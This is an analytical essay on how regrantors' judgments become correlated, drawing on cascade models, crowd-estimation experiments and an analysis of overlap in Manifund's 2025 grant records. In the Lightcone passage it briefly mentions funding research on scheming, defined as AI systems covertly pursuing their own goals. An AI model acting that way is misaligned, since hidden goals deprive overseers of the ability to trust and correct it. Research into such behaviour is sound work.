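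Regrantors often can't tell why they are a project's only supporter. *Select examples of adverse selection*, a grantmaker's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a new grantmaker who receives an unfunded application doesn't know its history. Other funders may never have seen it, or they may have rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't apply to the new grantmaker. Funding everything that looks promising invites the curse, but the post adds that well-coordinated grantmakers may be more likely to make correlated errors. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a discussion on the same forum, includes a proposal that grantmakers give open feedback whenever they think a project might do more harm than good. This would help with part of the problem, because a later regrantor could distinguish a warning from a lack of interest.

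Even unanimous rejection is weaker evidence when judges share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers are unanimously wrong about once in 20 million cases. If the hidden scores that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 cases, and at 0.5 about once in 66. Unanimity is still informative, because at 0.5 only about 4% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. But a regrantor who treated fourteen refusals from one network as independent would be far too confident in them.

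### Decisions in sequence

So far we have assumed that each regrantor decides without knowing what the others did. In practice, regrantors can often see earlier grants, and this makes their decisions correlated even when their private information is independent. It can also lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own information.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another whether to adopt something. In a regranting version of the model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Each regrantor has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and she sees earlier regrantors' decisions but not their impressions. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she flips a coin.

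The first regrantor follows her own impression. The second can infer that impression from her decision. If his own impression agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose the first two regrantors both say yes. The third knows that the first had a good impression and that the second probably did too, although he may have had a bad one and flipped a coin. If her own impression is bad, she calculates that the project still has a 57% chance of being good, so she says yes. She would also have said yes with a good impression, so the fourth regrantor learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him, so they all say yes whatever their own impressions. Similarly, if the first two refuse, everyone after them refuses.

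If the first two disagree, their impressions cancel out and the process starts again with the third. There is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two decisions and a 96% chance after four. With p as the accuracy of one impression, the probability that a long sequence settles on the right choice is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7 this is 75%, so the sequence settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. If thirteen people with the same impressions voted independently, their majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Even with three independent voters, the majority would be wrong 22% of the time, slightly less often than the sequence. A regrantor who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of predecessors improves her accuracy by only five percentage points.

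Cascades also affect whether a project gets any money. If every refusal is visible, a good project finds no backer whenever the first two regrantors refuse it, which happens about 20% of the time. If thirteen regrantors with equally accurate impressions decided independently, all of them would refuse a good project only about once in six million cases. But they would also fund 99% of bad projects, because at least one of them would almost always have a mistaken impression. When they decide in sequence, a bad project finds a backer only about 40% of the time. Like shared errors, watching one another leaves more good projects without money and stops more bad ones from getting it, and both effects are large. In real programmes refusals are harder to see than grants, so a regrantor may have to guess that others have turned a proposal down from how long it has gone unfunded.

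Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached similar conclusions independently. In his best-known example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants. Common opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the people have private information favouring B. The one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she goes with common opinion and picks A, and everyone else follows. If the second person had trusted her own information, the third would have learned from her choice, and everyone from the third person on would have chosen B.

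Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of options, only one of which pays off. If enough people choose independently, somebody will find it, but if they watch one another, there is a chance that nobody ever does, however many people there are. In a funding programme, the missed option would be a research direction that no one backs because the early grants went elsewhere.

### What breaks a cascade

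A long cascade rests on very little evidence. A hundred regrantors may have funded a project even though only the first two decisions contain any information about it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that new public evidence can break a cascade of any length, even if it is slightly less reliable than one person's private impression. The new evidence makes the next regrantor uncertain enough to use her own impression, so her decision again gives others information about the project. A later regrantor who knows more than her predecessors can also break the cascade.

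Published reasons are more reliable than an occasional shock. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, compares people who see only earlier actions with people who also see the private information behind them. In the second case, later decisions become almost certain to be right because they draw on everyone's information, including that of people who followed the crowd.

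Manifund's public explanations could let regrantors share what they privately know, depending on what the explanations contain. If a regrantor writes that she supervised the applicant for three months and that he finished two difficult experiments, she gives the others new evidence. If she writes that a respected colleague recommended him, readers learn only about another person's choice. Publishing can't remove shared errors, because the model assumes that the errors in people's private impressions are independent. Thirteen honest explanations based on the same mistaken essay would make the mistake look better supported.

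Grant sizes also carry information. Cascades form easily when the only choices are yes and no, because a slightly doubtful yes looks the same as a confident one. Banerjee expects this to be less of a problem when people can vary how much they invest. A regrantor who gives $5,000 instead of her usual $50,000 reveals some of her doubt, if others know that she could have given more and that the project could have used the money.

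The order of decisions also matters. If the best-informed person decides last, the others have already shown what they think. The 2021 review gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority. A programme could also hide the first few decisions until all of them are in, which both 1992 papers support. If the first five regrantors in the example decided blind and everyone else copied their majority, the followers would be wrong 16% of the time instead of 25%. However, waiting for those decisions would slow grantmaking, and speed is one of the main reasons for regranting.

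Rewarding originality helps too, according to Banerjee, although people may still follow a large enough crowd despite the reward for being first. Manifund's request that regrantors not merely replace a large funder's money also encourages originality, since a regrantor who copies that funder has not done what the donors asked. Even overconfidence can be useful. Someone who trusts her own impression too much will sometimes choose badly, but others can infer from her decisions what she thought.

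### When following others is rational

The third regrantor who says yes against her own impression is right to do so if she wants the best decision on that project, because the two earlier decisions together are stronger evidence than her impression. Like everyone in these models, she is not lazy or conformist, but later regrantors lose the information that her own judgment would have given them.

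Regrantors have more reason to follow the first person when she knows more than they do. If she is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, every later regrantor should copy her, and the whole sequence will be right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if all were equally informed at 70%. A leader who is rightly known to be slightly more accurate can therefore make the group less accurate. If she is right 90% of the time, copying her is much more accurate than the ordinary cascade, and a regrantor with no special knowledge of the project has little reason not to.

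*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes a larger version of the same arrangement, in which a "Senate" of one hundred people forms a joint opinion and everyone else follows it. The chance of error depends only on the senators, however many people follow them. If the senate were three regrantors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority would be wrong 22% of the time.

A regrantor can make the best decision and still inform others. If two colleagues have funded a project, she can fund it too because the balance of the evidence favors it, and write in her public explanation that her own impression of it was poor. The next regrantor then learns that one of the three people who looked at the project had doubts.

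## Experiments on groups whose members influence each other

The cascade model assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what others do. Experiments can test this, because researchers know the correct answers and can ask the same question of people who see one another's answers and people who don't. Most participants were students or volunteers recruited online, and they judged quiz questions and pop songs rather than grants.

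### When everyone sees the other estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and seated them in separate cubicles in groups of twelve. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders were recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. They learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after every round on another two, and saw everyone's earlier estimates on the other two. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs and a worse one earned less or nothing, so nobody gained by agreeing with the group.

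Across all questions, seeing other students' answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean as the group's answer, which limits the effect of very large guesses. On the murder question, the correct answer was 198, the ordinary average of all first guesses was 838, and the geometric mean was 174.

Social influence also shifted the estimates so that the true value lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates above and below the true value in each group of twelve and used the smaller count as the group's score, so the best possible score was six. Influence lowered this score by about one, while the students became more confident. Anyone who asked such a group for advice would have seen twelve people increasingly agree, and would have had little reason to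 suspect that their answer was no better than before.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that, in the same data, the individual students had become more accurate and had earned more money. Lorenz's team replied in a letter, *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011), that by the diversity prediction theorem, individual accuracy has to improve when diversity falls and the collective error stays the same. They worried that outsiders might assume the truth lies somewhere among the experts' answers when influence has already pushed it to the margin, a problem they called "collective tunnel vision".

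The two sides agree on the numbers, but which numbers matter depends on who will use the estimates. A donor who averages thirteen people's opinions gains almost nothing if the thirteen discuss them first, while a regrantor may well gain from seeing the others' estimates because she acts on her own.

Later experiments also found that individuals become more accurate. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, and their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers. It fell only to 9.8 after they saw them a second time. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found comparable improvements whether people saw all the other estimates or only their average. The format may matter more for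 diversity, since in Lorenz's experiment the truth moved further from the centre of the estimates when students saw only the average.

### Who sees whose answers

In Lorenz's groups, every member had the same access to everyone else. Becker, Brackbill and Centola varied the connections in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online, put them in groups of forty, and asked them to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone answered each question three times. In the groups with links, people first answered alone and then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to.

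In thirteen decentralised groups, each person had links to four others. In thirteen centralised groups, one person had links to all the others, who were linked only to that person. Eight groups had no links, and their members just answered three times. The table gives the error of the groups' average answers, in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Type of group | Error of first average | Error of final average |
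|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Four links each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person pulls the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person pulls the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Influence reduced the decentralised groups' error by about 11%, and the average estimate became more accurate in twelve of the thirteen groups. Individuals' average error fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76, compared with a fall from 1.00 to 0.97 among people who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

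In the star networks, the central person pulled the group towards the truth on 30 estimates and away from it on 27, which is close to chance. The central person could help without being accurate. If a jar holds 400 candies and the group's average is 300, a central guess of 600 is worse than the average but still pulls it in the right direction. The thirteen central people cut their own error from 0.98 to 0.78, because each saw the average of 39 others while the others saw only one guess.

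#### Why the average can improve

Influence doesn't change a decentralised group's average estimate if everyone has the same number of links and moves the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours. The average improves only if the more accurate people move less.

Suppose a project is worth 10 and three regrantors estimate it at 10, 16 and 22, an average of 16. Each then sees the average of the other two estimates, which is 19 for the first regrantor, 16 for the second and 13 for the third. If everyone moves halfway towards the average they see, the new estimates are 14.5, 16 and 17.5, and their average is still 16. If the accurate regrantor moves only a quarter of the way and the one who said 22 moves three quarters, the average falls to 14.5. If those fractions are reversed, it rises to 17.5. The estimates move closer together in all three cases, so an observer who saw only the convergence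 could not tell whether the average had become more accurate, less accurate or stayed the same.

Becker and colleagues found that among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those with larger first errors tended to revise more. The correlation was 0.25 over the whole experiment, 0.13 for the first revision and 0.37 for the second. In *Reply to Bruggeman* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), they write that their simulated groups improve on the condition that more accurate people trust themselves more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* tries to use a similar idea by accounting for how individuals respond to influence, instead of counting everyone equally. It starts with crowds whose members share a bias, where influence tends to draw estimates closer together around the wrong answer.

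#### How much weight a central person gets

Most of Becker's participants settled between their own answer and that of their neighbours. On average, these people gave their own answer 63% of the weight in the first revision and 74% in the second. If everyone in a forty-person star revised like this, the weight of the central person's first guess in the group's average would rise from 2.5% to about 38% after one revision and 44% after two. Assuming that the first guesses are independent and equally accurate, the effective number of judges would fall from 40 to about 7 and then to about 5.

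That would be a good trade if the central person were much better than the others, but Becker and colleagues filled the position at random, and skill barely carried over from one kind of question to another (the correlation between a person's errors was 0.04 for counts and prices and 0.03 for percentages). Grantmakers usually become central because colleagues respect them. If that respect is based on real skill, a star-shaped network of grantmakers should do better than these groups did. But the respect may come from seniority or an early success, in which case the experiment is a fairer comparison.

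Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation as the key network property behind a crowd's accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and concluded that whether influence helps depends on how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

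In Lorenz's data, for example, most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the average they saw was well above the typical guess. Moving towards it took most of them closer to the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the groups' error fell slightly. If the typical guess had been right, moving towards an average that far above it would have taken people further from the truth.

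Estimates of an unusual project could also have this shape, with most regrantors rating it low and one rating it very high. Showing everyone the average would make the others more favourable. That would be an improvement only if the project really is underrated, which the distribution of opinions can't show.

### When talking helps

The experiments described so far let people exchange only numbers. In conversation, people can also give reasons, and a good reason may help the group correct an error that would spread if members just averaged their estimates.

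*Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Participants answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual first answers.

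Participants talked only within their own group, so a bad argument in one group could not affect the others. Regrantors could copy this by discussing a proposal in several small groups that report separately. Keeping the groups independent is harder if the same few people belong to all of them, or if everyone has already read the same forum comments.

Groups can also benefit from choosing whom to listen to. In *Adaptive Social Networks Promote the Wisdom of Crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020), people estimated correlations from scatter plots over many rounds. When participants could change whom they followed and received feedback on performance, the group's estimates became more accurate than those of its best member. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that a changing network can give more influence to people who perform well. But people need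 to know who the best performers are to follow them. Participants in the experiment could find out at once, while the value of a research grant may still be in dispute years later.

### Following earlier choices

Regrantors often face a choice that someone else has already made, which is closer to the cascade model than to people revising their estimates over several rounds. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) reproduced that model by secretly choosing one of two urns and having participants guess in turn which it was. Each participant privately saw a draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses, but not the earlier draws, before announcing a guess. Correct guesses earned money. In most rounds where the first guesses favored one urn strongly enough to outweigh a private draw, later participants followed them, as the theory predicts.

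Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. Substantial cascades formed in that version too. Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a similar but weaker incentive to conform, because their budgets depend on a later panel's opinion.

#### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world.

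In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another in a single column with the most popular at the top. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently, and the ranked column increased the inequality. Different worlds also produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent visitors. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

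Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with visitors who differed considerably in age, background and musical taste. *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, showed visitors the true popularity ranking of songs in reverse. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the market as a whole did not come to match the false ranking.

The eight worlds are the most useful part of the design for a funding programme, because grantmakers see only one history of their field. If a research group has twelve backers, they can't find out whether it would have had twelve if the first grant had gone to another group. In the music market, the researchers could compare worlds and see that many songs owed part of their success to early luck, which visitors to a single world could not have seen.

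Unlike a grant, however, a download costs nothing, and a visitor can't be wrong about enjoying a song. Visitors also had no reason to avoid a popular song, whereas regrantors sometimes avoid a project that already has money.

#### Voting in turn

Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020) compared people who chose between two answers independently with people who voted one at a time and could see the earlier votes. In four laboratory sessions, majorities were right on 91 of 100 questions when people voted independently and on 78 when they saw earlier votes. Independent voting produced more correct majorities in three of the four sessions, and the other was a tie.

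*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, reports that individual votes nevertheless became more accurate on average. The cascade model also predicts that individual choices improve while group decisions get worse.

In a second experiment, held online, a hundred people answered each question one after another. On easy questions, the group eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult questions, an early wrong majority lasted through all hundred answers. Few people could have known enough to contradict it, and many who knew enough may have doubted themselves.

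Other experiments had found that people vote better after seeing one another's answers, and Frey and van de Rijt attribute the difference to the order of events. In those experiments everyone first voted independently and revised later, so the answers they saw already reflected each person's own information. Lorenz's and Becker's participants also answered alone first. A regrantor who discovers a project through a colleague's grant never makes that independent first judgment.

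### From quiz questions to grants

All the estimation and voting experiments had known answers, and Lorenz's students learned the truth a few minutes after their last guess. Regrantors have no known answers to check their judgments against, which matters most for the encouraging results. A group that adjusts whom it follows needs to know who was right, and Becker's groups improved because people with better answers held on to them. People can often tell whether they know roughly how many calories are in a meal, but a regrantor who refuses to change her mind about a research agenda may not be the one who understands it best. If stubbornness is unrelated to accuracy, influence in a decentralised network makes people's judgments more alike without improving their average.

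The participants were also strangers who could not reward one another. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded leaders, group pressure and persuasion, and called the remaining influence comparatively mild. Regrantors know each other's reputations, and some may later want a job or a grant from a colleague. They are therefore probably more prone than the participants to deference, which means adopting a view because of who holds it. But knowing each other also helps, because a regrantor can ask a colleague why she likes a project, and Navajas's experiments show how much a short discussion can improve a group's estimates.

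Even strangers share some errors before they influence each other. In Lorenz's data, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. In Becker's data, before anyone saw another answer, the average of forty people missed the truth by 0.70 standard deviations. If their errors had been unrelated and centred on the truth, it would have missed by only about 0.12. Adding the square of the group's error to the square of the spread of its answers (0.96) gives the total squared error, of which the shared part is about a third. That corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.35, if biases common to all the questions count as shared.

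The participants came from across the internet and had never met, so recruiting regrantors with no friends in common would not by itself bring ρ close to zero. The figure is not an estimate of ρ among regrantors, who may share more assumptions than internet users do but also have first-hand knowledge of particular applicants.

After two revisions in the decentralised groups, the shared part of the error had grown to more than half, yet both the individuals and their average were more accurate than before. Correlation rose because the differences between people shrank faster than their shared error. A donor who saw only the higher correlation would wrongly conclude that talking had made the group worse.

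For regrantors who decide alone, though, smaller errors do not always mean better decisions. Suppose a project is just worth funding but the network underrates it, and estimates follow a bell curve with the average errors and spreads from Becker's decentralised groups. Before people compare estimates, each regrantor has about a 23% chance of rating the project high enough to fund it, and the chance that at least one of thirteen does so is 97%. After they compare, the typical estimate is closer to the truth, but fewer estimates are above the bar, so each regrantor's chance falls to 13% and the group's to 84%. The people who would have funded the project were those who rated it higher than their colleagues did, and they lowered their ratings after seeing the other estimates.

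The same convergence protects against funding projects that only an unusually optimistic regrantor would support, as in the unilateralist's curse. Regrantors can keep some of the benefits of both convergence and independence by writing down their own estimates before reading anyone else's, and publishing them even if they later change their minds.

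## What the public grant records show

Regrantors don't publish first estimates of this kind. The nearest substitute is Manifund's grant index, which lists the regrantor, project, month and amount of every grant. In the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, fourteen people made 146 grants worth about $1.98m. One of them is Austin Chen, who founded and runs Manifund. Without him there are thirteen, the number that Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives for the year.

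### Counting shared projects

In the counts below, all grants with the same project title are one project, and a regrantor counts once per project however many payments they made. The index rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars, so the dollar totals are approximate. A pair is two regrantors who backed the same project, so a project with five backers has ten pairs.

| | All fourteen | Without Chen |
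|---|---|---|
| Projects | 88 | 74 |
| Projects with two or more regrantors | 25 | 16 |
| Money that went to shared projects | $1.28m of $1.98m (64%) | $1.02m of $1.89m (54%) |
| Pairs | 73 | 50 |

Chen has his own column because he backed 29 projects with grants averaging about $3,000, and 15 of the 25 shared projects include him. He also approves projects for the site. On one of them, he wrote that he was happy to approve it and would add a bit of money himself. A grant made that way is weaker evidence of a separate judgment than a grant from someone who sought the project out. Even without him, about a fifth of the projects received more than half of the money.

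That share depends a lot on the five grants to Forethought, which came to 18% of all the money in the cycle. If we leave out both Forethought and Chen, shared projects received 43%.

Most shared projects also had one main backer. Gavin Leech of Arb Research gave $97,000 to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI, and Chen added $3,000. Across the 25 shared projects, the largest backers supplied about 62% of the money. Second and later backers gave the remaining $480,000 or so, about a quarter of what the programme gave away. Counting only projects that received about $10,000 or more from each of at least two regrantors leaves ten shared projects with 51% of the money.

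The number of backers can also overstate a project's support. Four regrantors funded a pilot experiment on reducing people's need for sleep, the same number that funded the organisation behind LessWrong, but they gave the experiment $1,150 in total.

### The most shared projects and the solo bets

All five grants to Forethought date from February 2026. Manifund's index, which runs from newest to oldest, places Neel Nanda's $200,000 grant before the other four. This fits his statement that he had asked Forethought to apply.

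Four regrantors gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Thomas Larsen gave $10,000 in June 2025, Lauren Mangla $50,000 and Marius Hobbhahn $25,000 in December, and Alexandra Bates $50,000 in January 2026. Larsen and Mangla both wrote that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders. Both also worked for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and Mangla disclosed that the organisation was working with Lightcone on new projects. Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, noted that Lightcone was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. He had wanted to support individuals who study scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals.

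AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, received $97,000 from four regrantors. Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave $72,000 of it. Transluce's project on public oversight of AI received $10,000 from each of four regrantors in March 2026. The equal amounts suggest a common request or some coordination, but the index doesn't show whether there was either.

Some of these recipients are close to becoming grantmakers themselves. Manifund (2026) lists 34 people it would like as regrantors, including Lightcone's founder, a cofounder of the company that makes AI Digest, and a visiting scholar at Forethought.

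The largest grant to a project with no other funder on the site was Becker's $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney. Nanda alone gave $50,000 for a philanthropic advising project, and Larsen alone gave $40,000 to the research project "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". But Becker described his view of Lyptus as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", so one name in the index can represent the judgment of several people.

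Regrantors differed widely in how much their grants overlapped with those of others. Mangla, Bates and Ethan Perez gave about $310,000 between them, all of it to projects that other regrantors also funded. Becker gave about $351,000, and roughly three quarters of it went to projects that nobody else in the programme supported.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Some overlap would occur even if regrantors chose at random. If two regrantors choose *a* and *b* projects at random from the same *N* equally attractive ones, they will share *ab*/*N* on average. Ryan Kidd backed 36 projects and Nanda 20, and they shared six. Had they chosen at random from 100 such projects, they would have shared about seven on average.

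If there are N equally attractive projects, the expected overlap, summed over every two of the fourteen people, is 7,434/N pairs. Matching the 73 observed pairs requires an N of about 102. Without Chen, the expected number is 4,418/N, and matching the observed 50 requires an N of about 88.

If regrantors had about a hundred comparable projects to choose from, the total overlap is no more than chance would produce. If they had many more, the overlap is greater than chance would produce. The index lists only funded projects, so it doesn't show the size of the pool, but another AI safety round suggests how large it might be. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, the first round of grantmaking.ai, a funding project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications in 2026. Random choice from a pool of that size would produce about 13 pairs, fewer than a fifth of those observed. A pool of 300 would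 produce about 25.

But regrantors are supposed to do better than choosing at random. Suppose there were 581 proposals and every regrantor independently recognised the same hundred as worth funding. If each then chose at random from that hundred, there would be about 74 pairs. In grantmaking.ai's round, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, so a shortlist of about a hundred is plausible. But the number of pairs would be the same if the hundred were merely the proposals that appealed to regrantors because of their community's shared beliefs.

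The way the overlap is spread across projects does not fit random choice so well:

| Regrantors backing a project | Projects in the index | Expected from random choice among 102 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63 | 39 |
| Two | 12 | 27 |
| Three | 7 | 10 |
| Four or more | 6 | 2 or 3 |

Compared with what chance predicts, more projects were funded by only one regrantor, fewer by two or three, and more than twice as many reached four.

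Project size explains part of this. Kidd gave $600 to help someone present a poster at a conference in Tokyo, which left nothing for a second regrantor to fund. Larger projects can use money from several regrantors. Of the twenty projects that received the most money, twelve had more than one backer, compared with thirteen of the other 68. However, extra backers also increase a project's total, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of size.

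In 17 of the 25 shared projects, all the grants also came within a single calendar month. This timing may mean that regrantors followed one another, but they may also have responded to the same deadline. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, said in the title of its appeal that its funding would end in June 2025, and all its grants came that month. Every regrantor can see the public proposals on the site, so a new appeal can reach all of them at once even if they never talk.

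The programme-wide average also seems to describe neither Mangla nor Becker well. Mangla's four projects gave her 12 pairings with other regrantors, when random choice from a pool of 102 would give about five. Becker's six projects gave him four pairings, when random choice would give seven or eight. These numbers are small, and one popular project can change them a lot.

### Where the regrantors work

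Manifund (2025) announced its first ten regrantors for the cycle with their affiliations. Nine each worked at a different organisation, including Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo Research and the donor adviser Longview, and the tenth, Richard Ngo, was independent. Manifund wanted people from different cities, research areas, kinds of organisation and competing AI companies. Three of the ten do not appear in the grant index, so the group that spent the money was less varied than the group announced.

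The 2026 list is larger but has more people from the same places. Fifteen of the 34 were Manifund regrantors before. Six work at Anthropic, including Becker, who moved there from METR. Manifund also wants founders whom its earlier grants helped, such as Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, because they tend to know other promising people. Manifund praises a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund for an early grant to Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company where Chen used to work, and admits that it may be biased.

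The student mentioned earlier, the only person listed under "People with interesting networks", works in the field himself, at the AI safety organisation Constellation. Rachel Weinberg, who appears elsewhere on the list, also works there, and the 2025 announcement gave Constellation as Mangla's employer. The student may well still know people the others don't, and Manifund says it is interested in his ability to influence young people's careers.

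Manifund has also become more willing to recruit professional grantmakers. In 2025 it mostly avoided them, because people with other ways to move money may spend a regranting budget on things that would have been funded anyway. For 2026 it wants to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic. It argues that these grantmakers sometimes find projects too small, too odd or too far off topic for their employers. A regrantor from Coefficient Giving could fund what the institution won't, but her colleagues and training there will have shaped her judgment.

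Working for different employers probably helps regrantors find different people. Nanda meets young interpretability researchers through his mentoring, and Hobbhahn funded several projects on testing AI models, which is also the work of his organisation, Apollo. Having different employers does less to correct assumptions that all these organisations share, such as those about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

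### Who appears in more than one programme

Manifund says "there isn't a ton of overlap" between its 2026 list and the evaluators at Lightcone Commons, and a comparison of names supports this. Of the 34 people on Manifund's list, only Ngo and Oliver Habryka are among Lightcone's fifteen confirmed evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* named Leech among the people Habryka hoped to recruit, and he would be a third if he joined.

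Manifund kept the overlap small partly by favouring people who lack other good ways to make grants. This spreads budgets over more people, but it doesn't select for different opinions.

Other programmes reuse more of the same people. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) names three reviewers for the project's $1m round, and all three were Manifund regrantors in the 2025 cycle. Two people who now evaluate for Lightcone Commons also evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

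| Person | Manifund regranting | Lightcone Commons | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin Leech | Regrantor, on 2026 list | Invited or hoped for at launch | grantmaking.ai reviewer |
| Ryan Kidd | Regrantor, on 2026 list | | grantmaking.ai reviewer |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Regrantor, on 2026 list | | grantmaking.ai reviewer; leads Manifund's Falcon Fund |
| Richard Ngo | Regrantor, on 2026 list | Evaluator | |
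| Oliver Habryka | On 2026 list | Founder and evaluator | |
| Linchuan Zhang | On 2026 list | | Former Long-Term Future Fund manager |
| Caleb Parikh | | Evaluator | Headed the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Lowe Lundin | | Evaluator | Heads that fund's successor |
| Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz | | Evaluators | SFF evaluators in 2025 |

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. According to Manifund's bulletin, it set aside about $2.8m for its existing applicants and other projects, to be spent mainly through Lightcone's first round. The bulletin also reports that several outgoing managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, but he also evaluates for Lightcone. So although one fund closed and two others opened, some of the grantmakers are the same.

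Programmes also share applications. Lightcone imported current ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This gives applicants more chances to reach someone who likes their project. But two programmes may then fund the same project because both received the same application, so their co-funding is weaker evidence that each found it independently.

Lightcone's software could lead more funders to rely on the same people. A direct grantor who works for one funder can choose to be listed as available to others, and Habryka recommends using the existing list in his launch post as one of the easiest ways to start a new programme. Funders can also bring in their own evaluators, which would widen the pool if they recruited strangers.

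### The Future Fund's regranting in 2022

The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, the largest in the field's history, ran for less than a year. After inviting its first 21 regrantors, the fund said it would add more from its own networks and through a public form. It promised that the group wouldn't be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and said it would lean towards people who lacked easy access to money. When a reader asked for the regrantors' names, the fund said it had no plans to publish them for the time being. Without the names, outsiders can't do the kind of count that Manifund's index allows.

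*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reports that by early April the programme had more than 100 regrantors, and over 50 other people who could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random, to compare the roles. It set aside more than $100m for the experiment, and by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m, including 60 in AI worth about $11m.

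More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some very active ones had spent their whole budget and received another. At that rate, a hundred regrantors would provide fewer than fifty sources of judgment, and fewer still if the active ones thought alike.

The fund was pleased that most of the grants seemed to be opportunities it would not otherwise have known about, and that the grants looked about as good as those it found in other ways. It also liked that the programme could "cover for our own blind spots" and represent more viewpoints. Someone who worked on climate grants at the charity Founders Pledge recalled, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Uncorrelated Bets*, that FTX's founder had wanted regrantors partly to avoid bets that were too closely correlated. This account is second-hand, but it fits the fund's stated aims.

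Beckstead and colleagues at the fund estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants the staff would probably have been happy to make even without giving the regrantors much deference. They offered this as reassurance that the programme was not wasting money. It also implies that, for most of the money, regrantors found projects the staff had missed but judged them much as the staff would have. If so, the programme gave the fund new information about projects more than it gave it different opinions of them.

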